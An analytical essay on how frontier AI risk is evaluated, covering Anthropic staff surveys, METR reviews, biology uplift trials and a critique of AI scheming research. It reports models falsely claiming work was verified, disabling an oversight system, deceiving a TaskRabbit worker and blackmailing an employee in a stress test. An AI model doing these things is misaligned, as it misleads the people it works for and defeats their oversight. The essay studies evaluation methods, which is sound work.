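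The number of participants also matters. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees had said yes at any point, up to 17 per cent of the whole staff could plausibly have held that view. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs, because the heaviest users' work might have been unusually easy to automate. That is sensible, but less experienced users may also know less about what the model can do. METR recommended a larger sample and a description of how long each participant had used the model.

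METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science after months of public use. This evidence supports the conclusion, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic made the decision in February. Evidence from public use is helpful, but it comes too late to inform the release that produced it.

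Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and METR reports that the company made no redactions. The review is more credible because Anthropic let it appear despite its criticisms, but readers can't know how the possibility of a veto affected what METR wrote. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared.

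### After the survey

In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time the company did not follow up, but wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue". Publishing the original answers was an improvement. But a guess about the result of a follow-up was weaker evidence than an actual follow-up, and the company again assumed that the inconvenient answers were mistaken.

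Zvi objected that Anthropic asked whether the answers were consistent with the model falling short, when it should have asked whether they ruled out a replacement. He thought they did not. A company that wants to exclude a danger needs to explain why those five people out of 18 were wrong, even though they are a minority.

By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could either replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition covers a possibility that METR found missing from the February argument, that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction. Meeting the first is much harder than replacing one junior researcher, so the survey's main question no longer matched the decision.

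Anthropic's main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview fell short was its daily experience using the model. It described this as a qualitative judgment by one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and observing their work. The officer's view may have been much more informative than any survey, but outsiders can't calculate how well one person agrees with other graders. The company also admitted that the basis for the judgment was "inherently difficult to make legible", in effect because the model did so well on the tasks that formal tests could measure.

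Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses of the model inside the company, but has no section on a staff survey. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it told an employee that a revised reporting workflow was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the workflow failed as soon as the employee tried it.

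Such examples give readers something concrete to assess. But Anthropic had used Claude to search for mistakes, and a similar search through the work of human researchers would find mistakes too. To judge whether 41 in 886 suggests that the model can't do the job, readers would need the same figure for people who can do it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test, CoBench, that leaves less room for a grader's wishes to affect the result. Anthropic gives a model a copy of the company's code, records and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of that in September. The company chose this threshold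 itself, but had already published it in an August risk report, and each problem has a known answer.

METR also tested the September model over ten business days, interviewed an Anthropic researcher, and examined the company's own benchmark results. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that Anthropic's employees had overestimated how much Mythos Preview sped up their work when they put the average speedup at about fourfold. If so, staff surveys can make a model look more capable than it is.

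Better evidence has not made the decision easier. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic still judged that its models were not accelerating AI progress enough to cross the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the August report. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one and recommended that it do so next time.

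### Biology trials and a stricter bar

Tests of biological danger raise the same problem, because someone has to decide how much help from a model is too much. In one trial of Opus 4.6, PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. A low count would mean that people using the model could produce instructions that might work.

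In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning sign. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the verdict. But if users of a later model averaged three failures, that would trigger the warning under the old threshold but not the new one.

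Anthropic disclosed the rule change, and its reason for it may be right. But a developer that wants to release a model has more to gain from lowering that number than from raising it, so readers need to see the result under both the old and new rules, as they would after any change to a registered rubric.

Comparing models was also difficult because users of the previous model, Opus 4.5, had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The Opus 4.5 users averaged 5.6 failures, which makes Opus 4.6 look less dangerous, but the extra day could account for some or all of the difference.

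In a second trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology wrote plans for new biological procedures, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had registered two conditions for a worrying result, that the groups differ significantly and that at least some participants succeed fully. People using the model scored about twice as high as the others, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

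Zvi remarked that some people would call doubled performance "substantial uplift". The registered rule required more than that, and a plan that fails is less dangerous than one that works. But in a safety test, unlike in most research, people may hope to find no effect, and requiring statistical significance in a small trial then favours them. With ten people in each group, a trial would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large, about 60 per cent of the time.

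A developer could guard against this by registering the largest effect it would accept and requiring the trial to rule out anything larger. A trial that was too small would then count as inconclusive rather than reassuring.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour can make the opposite mistake. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare recent work on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want it to have. They all work at the UK AI Security Institute, and they say they want better evidence for the danger because they take it seriously.

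In early research on ape language, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson, who described herself as the mother of a gorilla called Koko, reported that Koko had learned more than a thousand signs. The researchers loved these animals and stood to become famous if the animals could talk. They often recorded the most impressive signs without working out how many would have occurred by chance.

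Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for Nim's chimpanzee relatives in the African jungle. He then recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, as people had with the horse Clever Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of begging for an orange. Terrace's verdict is especially convincing because he had wanted the opposite result. After he published it, the field lost its funding.

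Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

They also object to missing controls. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models took steps such as disabling an oversight system. To show that the conflict caused this, researchers would need to know how often the models did it without a conflict. If a model disables oversight in five of 100 runs with the conflict and four of 100 without it, the five transcripts are very weak evidence of scheming, though they may look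 sinister.

Finally, they think researchers attribute too much intent to the models. A model that writes "I must hide this" in an invented scenario may be continuing the story, just as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's wishes. Without an agreed definition of scheming, graders rely on their own impressions of whether a model is doing it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had worked on four of the papers discussed, welcomed the criticism and accepted much of it. He argued that the need for controls depends on the claim. They are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because researchers can very easily get misbehaviour by asking for it. They matter less for showing that a model can do something sophisticated, as long as chance could not produce it. They matter least in red-teaming, where researchers try to make a model break its rules,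 because a single violation disproves the claim that it always follows them.

Hubinger was much less sympathetic to the complaint about language. He replied that if a model is playing a character, words such as "believes" and "wants" are suitable for describing that character, which is what users interact with. He also objected to how the critics described an experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee. They wrote that the researchers had admitted in supplementary material that the scenario left the model few other options. Hubinger said the researchers had prominently presented the experiment as a stress test from the start.

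Hubinger's distinction between kinds of claim is useful, but whoever publishes a result has to make clear which kind it supports. The blackmail experiment shows that a model's training did not prevent blackmail under strong pressure. Without a clear headline, many readers will wrongly assume it also shows how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices. Hubinger thinks it unfair to blame researchers for every misreading, since they often can't predict how the public will react.

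### A fairer way to ask

A survey such as Anthropic's would be easy to improve. METR recommended neutral wording and either an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or a box where employees could enter any percentage. The question might be: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that this model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher in your team after three months of work on its tools?" The title would not mention a safety level, and nothing in the survey would tell employees what the company expected.

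Percentages would also let the company set a rule beforehand, for example that any average above 10 per cent counts as crossing the threshold. If 11 people answered 5 per cent, three answered 60 and two answered 95, the average would be about 27 per cent, so the model would count as having crossed it. Some people are bad at estimating probabilities, and METR doubts that employees can judge a model they have barely used, so the survey should not be the main evidence. But a reader would learn far more from those 16 numbers than from "0 of 16".

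Follow-ups should be symmetrical. The company could contact everyone whose answers conflict in either direction, including an employee who said that replacement was unlikely but reported that the model did a week's work in a day. It could also contact a few people chosen at random, and have someone outside the release team ask everyone the same questions. It would then publish the answers from before and after the follow-up, marking any that are missing.

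Studies of scheming also need to scrutinize all transcripts equally. Researchers who reread only the innocent-looking transcripts, searching for hidden deception, can only increase their count of scheming cases. They could instead mix test transcripts with control transcripts and have graders score them without knowing which is which. The graders would need a written definition of scheming, with borderline examples, before they started.

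Outside graders have less to gain from a particular verdict, but they also need to be free to publish it. METR wants companies to control only the removal of sensitive information from its reviews. It came closer to this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine internal models and confidential evidence. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to METR posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's report also states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

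Even an outside grader may hesitate to give a harsh verdict, because it depends on the company for access to the next model. The company could reduce the grader's fear of losing access by promising it before the verdict is known.
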